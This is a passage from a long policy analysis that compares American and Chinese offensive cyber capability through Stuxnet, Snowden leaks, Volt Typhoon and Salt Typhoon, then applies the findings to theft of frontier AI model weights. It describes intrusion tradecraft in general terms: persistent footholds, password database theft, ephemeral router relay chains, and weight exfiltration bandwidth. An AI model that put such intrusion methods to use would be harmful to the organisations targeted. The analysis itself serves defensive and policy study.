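A country with a capability of 80 and an intent of 0.5 for some objective gets 40 points, the same as a country with a capability of 50 and an intent of 0.8. The total therefore can't be used to distinguish a strong country that holds back from a weaker one that tries hard. It also combines hacking with domestic surveillance and technical standards. The separate capability rankings are more useful for comparing offence. The table shows where three countries rank among the 30.

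| Capability | United States | China | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | 1 | 3 | 23 |
| Foreign intelligence | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Defence | 1 | 29 | 7 |
| Domestic surveillance | 19 | 1 | 10 |

On these figures, the United States has the best offence, followed by Russia, and China has almost the worst defence. This would make American operations against China relatively easy.

Israel's ranking is a reason to distrust the index. It places Israel 23rd in offence, behind Brazil and Malaysia, although Israel helped build one of the most sophisticated cyberweapons ever discovered. Voo and colleagues suspect that China, Israel, Iran and North Korea in particular conceal their capabilities, and they concede that the index ranks secretive states too low. China's third place may therefore be too low. The United States' first place in defence is also hard to reconcile with Harding's testimony and the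 Council on Foreign Relations' conclusions.

Part of the problem is that the index uses known attacks, which Voo and colleagues take from two public databases without trying to measure how sophisticated they were. Russia overtook Britain between the 2020 and 2022 editions largely because more Russian operations had become public. An operation can improve a country's score only after someone has detected and reported it.

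### The record of American operations

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, is still the clearest demonstration of American skill. Akdağ's *Great Power Cyberpolitics and Global Cyberhegemony* describes it as an American and Israeli weapon that damaged many centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at an Iranian nuclear facility. The plant at Natanz had no internet connection, so the attackers had to get the program inside by other means. Once inside, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings, so its makers must have understood the plant in great detail. But Stuxnet is now sixteen years old, the United States built it with an ally, and Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching uranium.

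Documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave to journalists in 2013 are better evidence of the scale of American hacking. They included a secret intelligence budget, which recorded 231 offensive cyber operations by American agencies in 2011. Other documents described Shotgiant, an operation against the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker Huawei. The NSA broke into servers at the company's headquarters and copied emails and source code. It wanted to learn whether Huawei worked with the Chinese military and to find ways into the networks of other countries that bought Huawei's equipment. Shotgiant is the closest known American precedent for spying on a Chinese AI laboratory, because the target was a rich technology company with good engineers. However, it took place well over a decade ago, and its exposure gave every Chinese technology company a reason to improve its security.

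The NSA has also lost some of its tools. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them. One, EternalBlue, exploited a Windows flaw that let an attacker take over computers across a network. In 2017 North Korean hackers used it in WannaCry and Russian hackers used it in NotPetya, and both attacks did enormous damage around the world. The leak confirmed that the NSA had excellent tools, but it also meant that America's rivals could use them without developing anything as good. A ranking of countries by the quality of the tools they develop would not account for this.

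For most other operations, few details are public. Cyber Command first publicly acknowledged an offensive operation in 2016, six years after it was founded, when it said it had disrupted Islamic State propaganda. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* also mentions reports of a 2019 operation against Iranian intelligence, after Trump called off a direct strike.

The small number of known attacks may partly reflect caution. IISS thought politics and law constrained the United States more than China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Harding wants officials to approve operations by default unless an objector proves they are too risky. If Harding is right about the present rules, the United States can do more than it has done. But a capability that officials seldom agree to use is less useful, and a rival may reasonably give it less weight.

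### The blackout in Caracas

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Trump said afterwards that the city's lights were "largely turned off due to a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Cyber Command had helped clear a path for the raid. Officials later told The New York Times that cyberattacks had cut the power and disrupted air-defence radars, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. Robert Lee, the head of the industrial security company Dragos, thought this was technically possible.

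CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* gives reasons to doubt that a cyberattack caused the outages. Videos and photographs show heavy physical damage at three or more electrical substations, including large bullet holes, and experts who looked at the images thought the damage alone could explain the outages. Cyber Command referred CyberScoop's question to the Pentagon, which did not reply.

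Attackers can reverse a cyberattack quickly, but engineers need hours or days to repair equipment damaged by gunfire, so the length of the outages is a clue to their cause. SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro's capture substantiated* relays the officials' account that American hackers restored power in Caracas within minutes, while neighbourhoods near the military base had none for up to three days. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer, told CyberScoop that there had been no widespread blackout and that the affected areas lost power for a couple of hours. These accounts conflict, but long outages near the base suggest a combination of hacking and bombing rather than hacking alone.

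Even if the officials' account is correct, the grid was an easy target. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, told CyberScoop that it was "poorly defended, underfunded, under-resourced", and RUSI points out that it had been failing for years. Montgomery also estimated that learning how such a system works and what access is available would take months. If hackers did cut the power, the raid is evidence that American forces can prepare an attack well in advance and time it to the minute. It is much weaker evidence of what they could do to a well-maintained Chinese network whose owners expect an attack.

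### China's account

In August, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the United States the world's largest "hacking empire" and "eavesdropping empire". He was responding to the American seizure of web domains that, according to the FBI, Chinese state hackers had used. Lin said the accusation lacked evidence, that China opposes and combats hacking, and that the two countries should deal with each other as equals instead of applying double standards. *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, reports his remarks.

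Lin's main example was the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. Power grids, telephone networks and financial markets all need precisely synchronised clocks. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said it had "solid evidence" that the NSA had broken into the centre. According to the ministry, the NSA stole data from employees' phones in 2022 through a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service, then used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers, and deployed 42 hacking tools in 2023 and 2024. Lin described this as pre-positioning for large-scale destructive attacks, which is what the American government accuses Volt Typhoon of.

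The ministry gave dates and a method, and a Chinese government computer-security centre published a technical report. That is more than a bare accusation, but outsiders cannot examine the infected machines, and the ministry itself conducts most of China's foreign hacking. Dakota Cary, an analyst at the American security company SentinelOne, complained in 2024 that similar earlier Chinese accusations contained little technical evidence and relied heavily on old American leaks. A resemblance to known NSA tools would not be conclusive, because some of those tools leaked years ago and anyone has been able to copy them since.

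Lin said that Washington had never responded to the accusation. This silence is weak evidence, because most governments refuse to discuss their offensive operations whether or not an accusation is true. The time centre is a plausible target for the NSA, and the accusation may well be correct, but the public evidence does not prove it. If it is correct, American hackers got deep into a sensitive Chinese institution, and Chinese investigators eventually detected them.

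Feng also reports on a group called NightEagle, which an unnamed expert describes as American. The expert said the group had been stealing secrets from Chinese semiconductor, quantum and AI organisations since at least 2023, and had begun targeting users of large AI models as that industry grew. The group stole emails from important accounts at one victim for nearly a year. The security company 360 told Feng that it had identified 60 foreign hacking groups, and that "North American" groups had attacked energy, telecommunications and transport networks in 2025. Other Chinese figures are less useful. For example, a government centre counted more than 270,000 foreign cyberattacks on the 2025 Asian Winter Games, but the total could only be that large if it included many minor automated probes.

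Akdağ's academic article partly supports the Chinese description. It examines American policy from 2003 to 2023 and concludes that the United States seeks global dominance in cyberspace by offensive means to make itself more secure. Akdağ presents this as a test of a theory about how great powers behave. The argument concerns American aims, however, and does not establish that the United States has achieved dominance.

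### Why known operations cannot rank the two countries

The bias in counts of known operations is easiest to see as a multiplication:

known operations = actual operations × share detected × share made public

Suppose two countries each carry out 1,000 operations a year. Victims detect 10 per cent of the first country's operations and make 80 per cent of those public, so the world learns of 80. Victims detect 5 per cent of the second country's operations and make 10 per cent of those public, so the world learns of 5. The first country appears sixteen times as active as the second, even though they are equally active and the second has better hackers.

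These numbers are invented, but the real ones probably differ in the same direction. IISS's *China's Cyber Influencing and Interference* (2022) notes that most information about Chinese operations comes from the American government and American companies. That information is far from complete, and these sources usually publish only what serves a political or commercial purpose. American security companies can win customers by exposing Chinese hackers, but they have little to gain from exposing their own government's hackers. Some foreign companies do publish on American operations. The Russian firm Kaspersky described a group widely believed to be part of the NSA in 2015, and 360 regularly accuses the agency. Western readers tend to give such reports less weight, sometimes for good reason.

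Journalism reveals more about American cyber operations than about Chinese ones. IISS found no Chinese reporting comparable to the credible coverage of American operations, and no significant memoirs by retired Chinese officials. Outsiders therefore learn about American hacking mainly from leaks, reporters and boastful politicians, while they learn about Chinese hacking mainly from its victims. Skingsley (2023) also writes in *Offensive cyber operations* that secrecy had until recently limited open discussion of how states use offensive cyber capabilities.

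American hackers are caught less often than Chinese ones, but this could reflect excellent stealth, few operations, weak detection by the victims or a reluctance to publish, so it doesn't establish that the United States is better. The budget that Snowden leaked rules out few operations as the explanation for 2011, when there were 231, almost none of which had otherwise become public. Nobody has published an equivalent document for a recent year.

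Leaked internal documents avoid the problem of detection, but the available leaks are a poor basis for comparing the two countries. Snowden's documents came from the most capable American agency and are now at least thirteen years old. The best Chinese leak, the i-Soon files of 2024, came from a contractor that worked for several agencies.

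## What Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon show about each side

Shah, Ferren and others who think China has caught up rely heavily on two hacking campaigns, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Governments seldom publish much about state hacking, but the United States and its allies have issued long technical advisories on both. The advisories describe the victims' mistakes as well as the hackers' methods, and those mistakes greatly affect what one can conclude from the campaigns.

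### Volt Typhoon

Microsoft and the Five Eyes governments disclosed Volt Typhoon on 24 May 2023. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the campaign from mid-2021 and notes that Microsoft had only "medium confidence" that its purpose was to gain the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

By February 2024, American agencies had investigated break-ins at several victims and were more confident in their assessment. In CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), written jointly with the NSA and the FBI, they expressed "high confidence" that the group was pre-positioning itself to disrupt infrastructure. They had also found signs that it had kept access to some networks for at least five years, which would date the earliest intrusions to early 2019 or before,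 at least two years earlier than Bamber and Shelley's starting date. The agencies attribute the group to the Chinese state but do not name the ministry or military unit that runs it.

Most of the confirmed victims were communications, energy, transport and water organisations on the American mainland and in territories such as Guam, a Pacific island with large military bases. Some were small and had little security, but supplied larger organisations or important places.

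The break-ins usually followed the same pattern. The hackers studied the victim's network and staff, entered through an edge device such as a firewall, and obtained an administrator's password. They then copied the database that holds every user's password in scrambled form, to crack the passwords on their own machines. After that they did very little except return for fresh passwords. At one victim they probably copied the database from three servers over four years.

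At one water utility, the hackers spent nine months moving from server to server until they reached one next to the equipment that runs the plant. It held saved connections to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation, which might have let them into those systems. At another victim, they got into a control system itself. They also collected diagrams of control equipment, which would be of little use for ordinary spying but would help someone plan a blackout.

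No public report describes Volt Typhoon switching anything off. The campaign shows that the group gained access to systems, and its ability to disrupt them is inferred from that access. The inference is reasonable for a brief outage but weaker for a long one, because engineers can often run pumps and switches by hand while they repair the computers.

The agencies thought the pattern was inconsistent with ordinary espionage, but Michael Horka, a researcher at the telecommunications company Lumen, has since seen the group copy documents about military operations. He told Zetter that its work is "a combination of the two" (*Silent Train*, 2026).

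Volt Typhoon is still active. The FBI cleared its software from hundreds of hijacked routers in the winter of 2023–24, but Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024) reports that the group quickly set up new servers and was sending traffic through routers in New Caledonia by September 2024. It had also prepared a replacement before the takedown. Lumen's *Silent Train* (2026) describes this replacement, a system of relays that the company's researchers first saw in regular use in November 2023. The hackers link several hijacked routers and other devices into a chain, enter one target through it, then erase their traces and discard the chain. In Kapko's *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (2026), Horka said that the group could build a new chain in under two minutes and that sessions averaged about four hours.

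Lumen notified hundreds of victims over three years, and many of them have presumably expelled the hackers, but Horka warned that the findings are not a complete count. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites sources who say the campaign also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. As of late 2026, nobody outside the group can say how many footholds it still has.

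### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon's known purpose is spying. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory by agencies from thirteen countries, traces the activity back to at least 2021, three years before the American government disclosed it. The agencies avoid the name Salt Typhoon because security companies define the group in different ways, and the activity the agencies investigated only partly overlaps with the group's. Counts of Salt Typhoon's victims may therefore not all refer to the same hackers.

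Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine major American telecommunications and broadband providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) also lists Viasat, Charter and Windstream, and puts the total number of companies in the hundreds. The larger figure presumably includes smaller firms and firms in other industries.

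The Salt Typhoon hackers wanted phone records and intelligence on senior American officials. They also entered government, transport, hotel and military networks in several countries. Government agencies think the combined data could let Chinese intelligence follow its targets around the world, using phone records to see whom they talk to and hotel and travel records to see where they go.

The hackers did much of their work on routers, the machines that direct traffic through a network. They got in through known flaws, changed the settings so they could return, and sometimes had a router send them a copy of the traffic passing through it. They also used trusted connections between companies to move from one to another, so a provider that looked after its own equipment could still be exposed through a careless partner.

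The agencies linked the activity to Chinese companies, such as Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, that sell products and services to the Ministry of State Security and several units of the People's Liberation Army. The same theft may therefore have served several customers, as with i-Soon.

It is hard to tell how fully the victims have removed Salt Typhoon from their networks. AT&T and Verizon said at the end of 2024 that their networks were clear, but eight months later the agencies were still urging companies to search for intruders and warning that the hackers may return to systems they had already entered. In August 2026, a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment, data-centre space and network links in the United States despite earlier efforts to push them out. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta,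 2026) reports that one of the retained networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon servers. *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026) describes these links as footholds that the investigators tied to the hack. Appearing on a route is weak evidence that a carrier was complicit, because internet traffic often crosses networks whose owners know nothing about it.

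### China's denials and the meeting in Geneva

China denies responsibility for both campaigns. Its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, a state body, published three reports on Volt Typhoon in 2024. The center claimed that technical clues pointed to Dark Power, a ransomware gang. It accused American intelligence agencies of inventing a Chinese state group to win bigger budgets and preserve surveillance powers that Congress was then debating. It also cited Marble, a CIA tool for disguising the origin of malware, which WikiLeaks exposed in 2017.

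Parts of this are true. American agencies do cite Chinese hacking when they ask for money, as Wray did, and Marble existed. But neither fact shows who broke into the water utility. A ransom gang makes its money by announcing itself, so it would have little reason to spend nine months there silently. Several companies besides Microsoft have also tracked the group, and they would all have to be mistaken or complicit for this account to be right. Most of these companies are American, though, and outsiders cannot examine the evidence that ties the hackers to the Chinese government.

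In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials, at a December 2024 meeting in Geneva, had linked the intrusions into American infrastructure to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission and a warning.

If the account is accurate, it undermines the claim that the United States invented Volt Typhoon. It would also support the view that the group was pre-positioning, because a threat to infrastructure can deter the United States only if the United States knows about it. But the account came from unnamed people describing the American side's impression, and a Chinese diplomat might exploit American fears without confirming anything. It adds some weight to an already strong attribution. It concerned only the infrastructure intrusions, so it is not evidence about Salt Typhoon.

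### Skill, scale or weak defence

A successful break-in can have three explanations:

- **Exceptional skill:** the hackers can enter networks that would keep almost anyone else out.
- **Scale and patience:** the hackers are competent but not unusual, and they succeed because they try a great many targets and keep coming back.
- **Weak defence:** the victim was so poorly protected that many other attackers could have done the same.

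Exceptional skill, scale and weak defences can each partly explain the same campaign, but they lead to different predictions about a well-defended target. Exceptional skill would still work against it, scale would help if the attacker got enough attempts, and weak defences elsewhere wouldn't help at all.

Salt Typhoon's success seems to have come mostly from scale and weak defence. The NSA and its partners found that the hackers were having "considerable success" with publicly known flaws and "other avoidable weaknesses", and had not seen them use any zero-days. One of the flaws the agencies listed dates from 2018, so the victims had had years to install the fix.

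The campaign provides little evidence of exceptional technical skill, but it does not show that the hackers lack it. The agencies called the hackers' ways of getting in "a critical information gap", so they cannot rule out zero-days in the cases they don't understand. The hackers may also have been saving their zero-days for harder targets.

T-Mobile's experience supports the weak-defence explanation. Its security staff spent months looking for suspicious activity and found the intruders early. Its security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues then went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of the compromised system. SC Media reports that the company largely avoided the wide breach that other carriers suffered. This shows that an alert company could catch this group, but one case cannot prove that better security would have protected the other carriers, and the hackers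 may have tried less hard at T-Mobile.

The American government also had a warning in June 2022, when a report commissioned by CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's telecommunications networks. CISA withheld the report for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publication in 2022 would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. His claim is plausible but goes further than the evidence. One weakness the report identified was SS7, an old system that telephone networks use to exchange information about calls. Former officials told Gallagher that Salt Typhoon used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to break into the networks. Fixing SS7 alone would therefore not have stopped the hackers, although a broad standard that forced carriers to update their routers might have.

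The evidence on Volt Typhoon is more mixed, and it has changed. According to the 2024 advisory, the hackers often used publicly available attack code against known flaws but were also "adept" at finding zero-days. In one confirmed case, they probably came in through an unpatched firewall, then found a powerful administrator's account improperly stored on it. CISA's top three recommendations in the advisory were to install patches, use phishing-resistant logins, and turn on logging, all of which any competent company should already have been doing.

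The defenders also partly account for the five-year footholds. If a network keeps no login records, its owner cannot tell how long an intruder has been there, and the intruder has little reason to hurry. But the hackers also worked to stay hidden by deleting selected records and using administrative tools already on the network, and they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside normal working hours.

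Zetter notes that officials had called the group highly sophisticated for years while offering little evidence. Lumen's findings provide some. Lumen helped uncover four confirmed zero-days and a likely fifth that the group had used, mainly in software that companies use to manage many machines at once. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Cisco SD-WAN Zero-Day Exploitation Tied to Volt Typhoon's 'Silent Train' Network* that Cisco's researchers also linked an attack on one of Cisco's products to servers and devices that overlap with the relay system. The hackers reserved particular types of device for particular positions in a chain, which suggests careful planning, and Horka calls this kind of organisation "very, very rare".

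Lumen sells security services and benefits when attackers seem formidable, but its account is specific enough to take seriously. The account makes exceptional skill a better explanation for Volt Typhoon than it was in 2024, at least for concealment. The concealment was still imperfect, since Lumen watched the relay system for most of the time it is known to have operated and quietly disrupted parts of it.

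Old home routers are easy to take over because their owners rarely update them, so a network of hijacked devices is not by itself a sign of great skill. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) quotes an advisory by the United States and its partners that calls such networks "low-cost, low-risk, deniable". One of them, Raptor Train, infected more than 200,000 devices. Volt Typhoon stands out for its disciplined use of hijacked devices.

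The number of victims is a poor measure of skill for a similar reason. Suppose, as an illustration, that a group probes 10,000 organisations and 3 per cent of them have an outdated firewall that anyone with the right code could get through. The group gets into 300 organisations without being able to enter a well-kept network. Investigators then study the 300 successes and hear little about the 9,700 failures. One would therefore expect hundreds of victims from a competent and persistent group as well as from a brilliant one.

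The two campaigns are strong evidence that China can keep large operations going for years, even after exposure. They are also equally strong evidence that important American companies neglected basic precautions. They show an American strength too, since government agencies and private companies found both groups and described their methods in detail. But neither campaign involved American hacking, so they cannot establish that China's offence now equals America's.

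### What carries over to AI laboratories

Persistent access would also be useful against a frontier AI laboratory, which releases new models every few months. An intruder who stayed for even a year could have a chance to steal several generations of weights, and one who was still there when the laboratory finished its best model would not need to break in again. The Volt Typhoon record also suggests that exposing a Chinese group or taking away its routers may not make it abandon a valuable target.

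Volt Typhoon targeted companies that manage computers for other firms, presumably because those companies have access to their customers' networks, and Salt Typhoon moved between telephone companies through trusted links. An AI laboratory depends on cloud providers, contractors and software suppliers, and an intruder might get around the laboratory's own defences through any of them. Blocking foreign addresses would do little to stop an intruder who connects through relays inside the United States, because the connection can look like that of an employee working from home.

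The success rate of these intrusions applies much less well to the theft of AI models. Volt Typhoon could often choose among many possible victims, and if one water utility kept it out, another might do nearly as well. A thief who wants the best American model has only a handful of companies to choose from. Those companies can also afford far more security than a small utility, though they may not have spent the money well. Later ratings of their security are better evidence of whether they have than the breaches of telephone companies.

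Stealing a large model's weights also means moving far more data than stealing passwords and network diagrams, because the weights can take up several terabytes. For example, sending 3 terabytes through a hijacked home router at 20 megabits per second would take about 83 four-hour sessions of 36 gigabytes each, or about two weeks of continuous transfer. A laboratory that monitored its outgoing traffic would have a good chance of noticing.

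A skilled thief would probably avoid that bottleneck by renting fast servers, and Salt Typhoon took a huge volume of telephone data. But telephone networks carry large amounts of traffic to the outside world, which makes extra traffic easier to hide. A server that stores weights rarely needs to send them outside the laboratory's own systems, so the laboratory can restrict the server's outgoing connection. The size of the weights is an obstacle only if the laboratory does this, because several terabytes could leave in hours over a fast, unmonitored connection.

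The best comparison for a laboratory may be the defence contractors and government networks on Lumen's list of victims. If Volt Typhoon entered well-protected organisations, that would be a much worse sign for the laboratories than break-ins at any number of waterworks. However, "defence contractor" can mean a giant arms company or a small parts supplier, and entering an office network is easier than reaching the isolated systems where a careful contractor keeps its secrets. Similarly, an intruder in a laboratory might read employees' email for months without reaching the model weights.

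Volt Typhoon could also harm a laboratory without entering its network. CISA and its partners said the group's access might allow it, for example, to tamper with server-room cooling and with energy and water controls. AI data centres need enormous amounts of electricity and constant cooling, so an attack on a local utility could interrupt a training run even if the laboratory's own security were excellent. The laboratory could usually resume from a saved copy once the power came back. Such an attack would gain China only a few days, while cutting off service to ordinary households and revealing access that China seems to be saving for a war or a major crisis.

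## Race arguments that start from Chinese theft

Many writers on AI agree that China can steal what American laboratories build, but they disagree about how to respond. Some want the laboratories to tighten their security and keep racing. Others want them to slow down until they are secure, or want Congress to withhold public support from companies that cannot protect their models. Opponents of a slowdown reply that China would use the time to catch up.

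### Secure the laboratories and keep racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people, might arrive around 2027. He expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to follow soon after, and thought that leading in it by even a few months could be decisive in a war. American laboratories were ahead and had stopped publishing their discoveries, so he expected their lead to grow to years if they could keep their secrets.

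A thief could take a model's weights or the ideas behind it. Aschenbrenner did not worry much about theft of the weights that existed in 2024. In his worst case, China would steal a later model that could do AI research by itself, just as such models were about to start building better ones very quickly. China could then use the stolen model to build better ones too, however far behind it had been.

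He considered the ideas more urgent because the laboratories were already developing those that would lead to AGI. He estimated that better algorithms make computing power about three times as productive each year. At that rate, two years of discoveries, if kept secret, would be worth about ten times as much computing power, and four years of discoveries about a hundred times as much. He also estimated that American export controls on chips raise Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold, so leaking one year's discoveries would cancel the effect of the controls.

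Aschenbrenner thought these secrets were easy to steal because thousands of people knew the most important ones, the laboratories did almost no background checks, and researchers talked about their work at parties. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any laboratory, rated itself at the lowest of its own five security levels. He cited Wray's claim about the size of China's hacking programme, and expected China to spend billions of dollars and assign thousands of people to stealing the secrets once its leaders understood what AGI would mean.

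He proposed security on a military scale: data centres with no connection to outside networks, researchers working in rooms built for classified material, strict vetting, and regular test attacks by the NSA. He doubted that companies could do this alone. An unnamed security expert told him that even after a private crash programme, China could probably steal the weights if that were its top priority, and that reducing the chance below 10% would more or less require a government project.

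Aschenbrenner argued that a theft would be dangerous even if the United States stayed narrowly ahead afterwards, as some people think it would. China might still win by building data centres faster. He also considered a narrow lead dangerous in itself, because a country only one to two months ahead would have to rush through the most dangerous period with no time for safety. With a lead of one to two years, it could spend an extra six months making sure that a superintelligent system did what its developers intended.

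Others object that strict security slows research. Aschenbrenner answered that a 10 per cent slowdown might hurt one company against its competitors, but that the country would gain if every company accepted it, because slower progress that stays secret would give it a bigger advantage than full-speed progress that China gets immediately. He also thought that tightening security gradually would slow research less than doing it all at once in a crisis.

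That comparison assumes that everything leaks without the new measures and nothing leaks with them. Suppose instead that there is a 50 per cent chance of a theft that wipes out the whole lead, and that good security slows research by 10 per cent for two years, a loss of 2.4 months of progress. If the lead is twelve months, security increases the expected lead if it reduces the chance of theft to below about 38 per cent. If the lead is six months, security has to reduce the chance to below about 17 per cent, because 2.4 months is a larger share of the lead. Recent estimates of the lead are around six or seven months, not the years that Aschenbrenner expected.

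The essayist Richard Hanania doubts that China would make an all-out effort on AI. China imprisoned He Jiankui, the scientist who created the first gene-edited baby, although some Westerners had predicted that the country would use genetic engineering to make its population more intelligent. Hanania thinks Chinese officials often take their cues from the West, so loud American talk of AI as a weapon could provoke China into racing. He would secure the laboratories quietly. He adds that the United States could also slow down on its own if China is not racing and the safety problems prove hard to solve.

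### What the size of China's hacking programme adds

Aschenbrenner's argument depends mostly on how weak the laboratories' defences were, and less on Wray's claim than it seems to. Many of the weaknesses he describes can be exploited without hacking. The engineer Linwei Ding stole AI secrets from Google by pasting them into a notes application on his work laptop, converting them to PDFs and uploading them to his own account. Aschenbrenner also imagines a Chinese laboratory hiring away a researcher for $100 million. A country with a tenth of China's hackers could do either, and Aschenbrenner thought the laboratories could not keep out North Korea.

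He also lists impressive feats by intelligence services, not all of them Chinese. One of these, getting inside an isolated nuclear weapons programme, sounds like Stuxnet, an American and Israeli operation.

The size of China's programme would matter more against a well-defended laboratory, since China could keep trying to get in through different suppliers, employees and cloud providers. But it would have to make the theft a high priority, and its best hackers might still fail.

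Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, gave Congress's China commission some reasons to doubt that theft has been a top priority for China. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn 2026) describes Chinese companies as competing mainly for reach, with free models that are good enough for many uses. The Chinese government blocks American AI services and may fear that American developers have hidden triggers in their models. When Lohn testified in April 2026, China had not bought any of the advanced chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. But Lohn thinks the motive to steal is growing. The best models now help with hacking, and Anthropic had not made its new model, Mythos, generally available, so China could not test it without stealing it.

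Aschenbrenner also predicted that the laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Ding's theft does not fulfil this prediction because it took place earlier, in 2022 and 2023.

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, was one of the breakthroughs Aschenbrenner had in mind, and it did reach China quickly. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, notes that most American companies had not yet publicly matched OpenAI's work on such models. A House committee thought it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. But distillation uses a model's answers and does not require a leak from inside the laboratory, and DeepSeek also made discoveries of its own.

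Aschenbrenner was right that China would soon have some of these techniques, but there is no public proof that it got them the way he predicted. The lack of proof doesn't show he was wrong, because an undetected leak would look much the same from outside as no leak.

### The Gladstone report

Ten months after Aschenbrenner's essays, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government, published *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). The report draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former state hackers, and includes evidence from people who had worked inside the laboratories. They conclude that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier laboratory, and that "there is no lead for us to lose" until the laboratories are secure.

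Their most specific evidence comes from a former OpenAI researcher who described two security flaws. One gave users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights from its servers undetected. The researcher said that security staff and managers knew about the flaws but left them unfixed for months. Other interviewees said that a single idea, which one expert could explain to another in ten minutes, might make training ten times as efficient. A former intelligence official said that unpublished Google research had reached university students in China.

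Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said it was unclear what the claims referred to, but that they "appear outdated". The Harrises themselves say security at the laboratories improved somewhat over the previous year, but not enough to stop a state.

The flaws are evidence that someone could have stolen OpenAI's weights, but they don't show that China did. The claim that China has penetrated every laboratory relies heavily on the judgement of unnamed former officials, who may know of secret cases but may also tend to assume the worst. The Harrises also repeat Wray's claim about size, so their report and Aschenbrenner's essays are not fully independent. Greg Allen, an AI expert at CSIS, gave a simpler reason to worry when he told TIME that criminal gangs had already hacked the chipmaker Nvidia and that China's intelligence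 services are far more capable.

One of the Harrises' examples weakens their case for secrecy. To show how valuable a simple idea can be, they cite three techniques that they say made DeepSeek's training more than ten times as efficient. But DeepSeek developed those techniques itself. If Chinese companies can make discoveries of that size on their own, keeping American discoveries secret will protect less of the US lead.

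Like Aschenbrenner, the Harrises think security has to improve while the race continues. They take no position on whether the government should run its own superintelligence project, but they want work on secure facilities to start immediately and the NSA to help the laboratories directly. They also warn that clumsy security could lose the race as surely as theft could, and recommend developing tools to speed up secure research.

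### What is left of a six-month lead

The Harrises write that when an adversary steals a model's weights, the victim's lead in basic training "instantly goes to zero". They add that the United States could still keep an overall lead if it had more computing power to run the model.

Suppose an American laboratory finishes training a model that is six months ahead of China's best, and Chinese hackers steal its weights one month later. The Americans have had one month to improve on the model, so the theft cuts their lead from six months to one. After that, the lead depends on how quickly each side progresses.

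Extra computing power speeds up research, but less than proportionally. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, estimates that 3.5 times as much computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If the same square-root relationship held for a China with a fifth of the Americans' computing power, it would work at about 45 per cent of their speed (1 ÷ √5) after stealing a model, and the American lead would grow by about 0.55 months each month. This calculation assumes that the two sides have equally good researchers, that China steals only once, and that it improves the stolen model without further help from American work.

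The table measures the lead by how long ago the Americans had a model as good as China's best.

| Months after training ends | Lead if the thief has equal computing power | Lead if the thief has a fifth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the theft) | 1 month | 1 month |
| 4 | 1 month | 2.7 months |
| 7 | 1 month | 4.3 months |
| 10 | 1 month | 6 months |

If China has as much computing power as the United States, the theft permanently cuts the American lead by five months. If China has a fifth as much, the effect of the theft is gone after nine months. The lead would not then grow much beyond six months, because China could go back to its own models, which were only six months behind before the theft.

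Computing power also limits how much the thief can use the model. If the Americans can run a million copies, a thief with a fifth of their computing power can run only 200,000. The Americans could also spend more computing power on each question, which usually produces better answers from the same weights.

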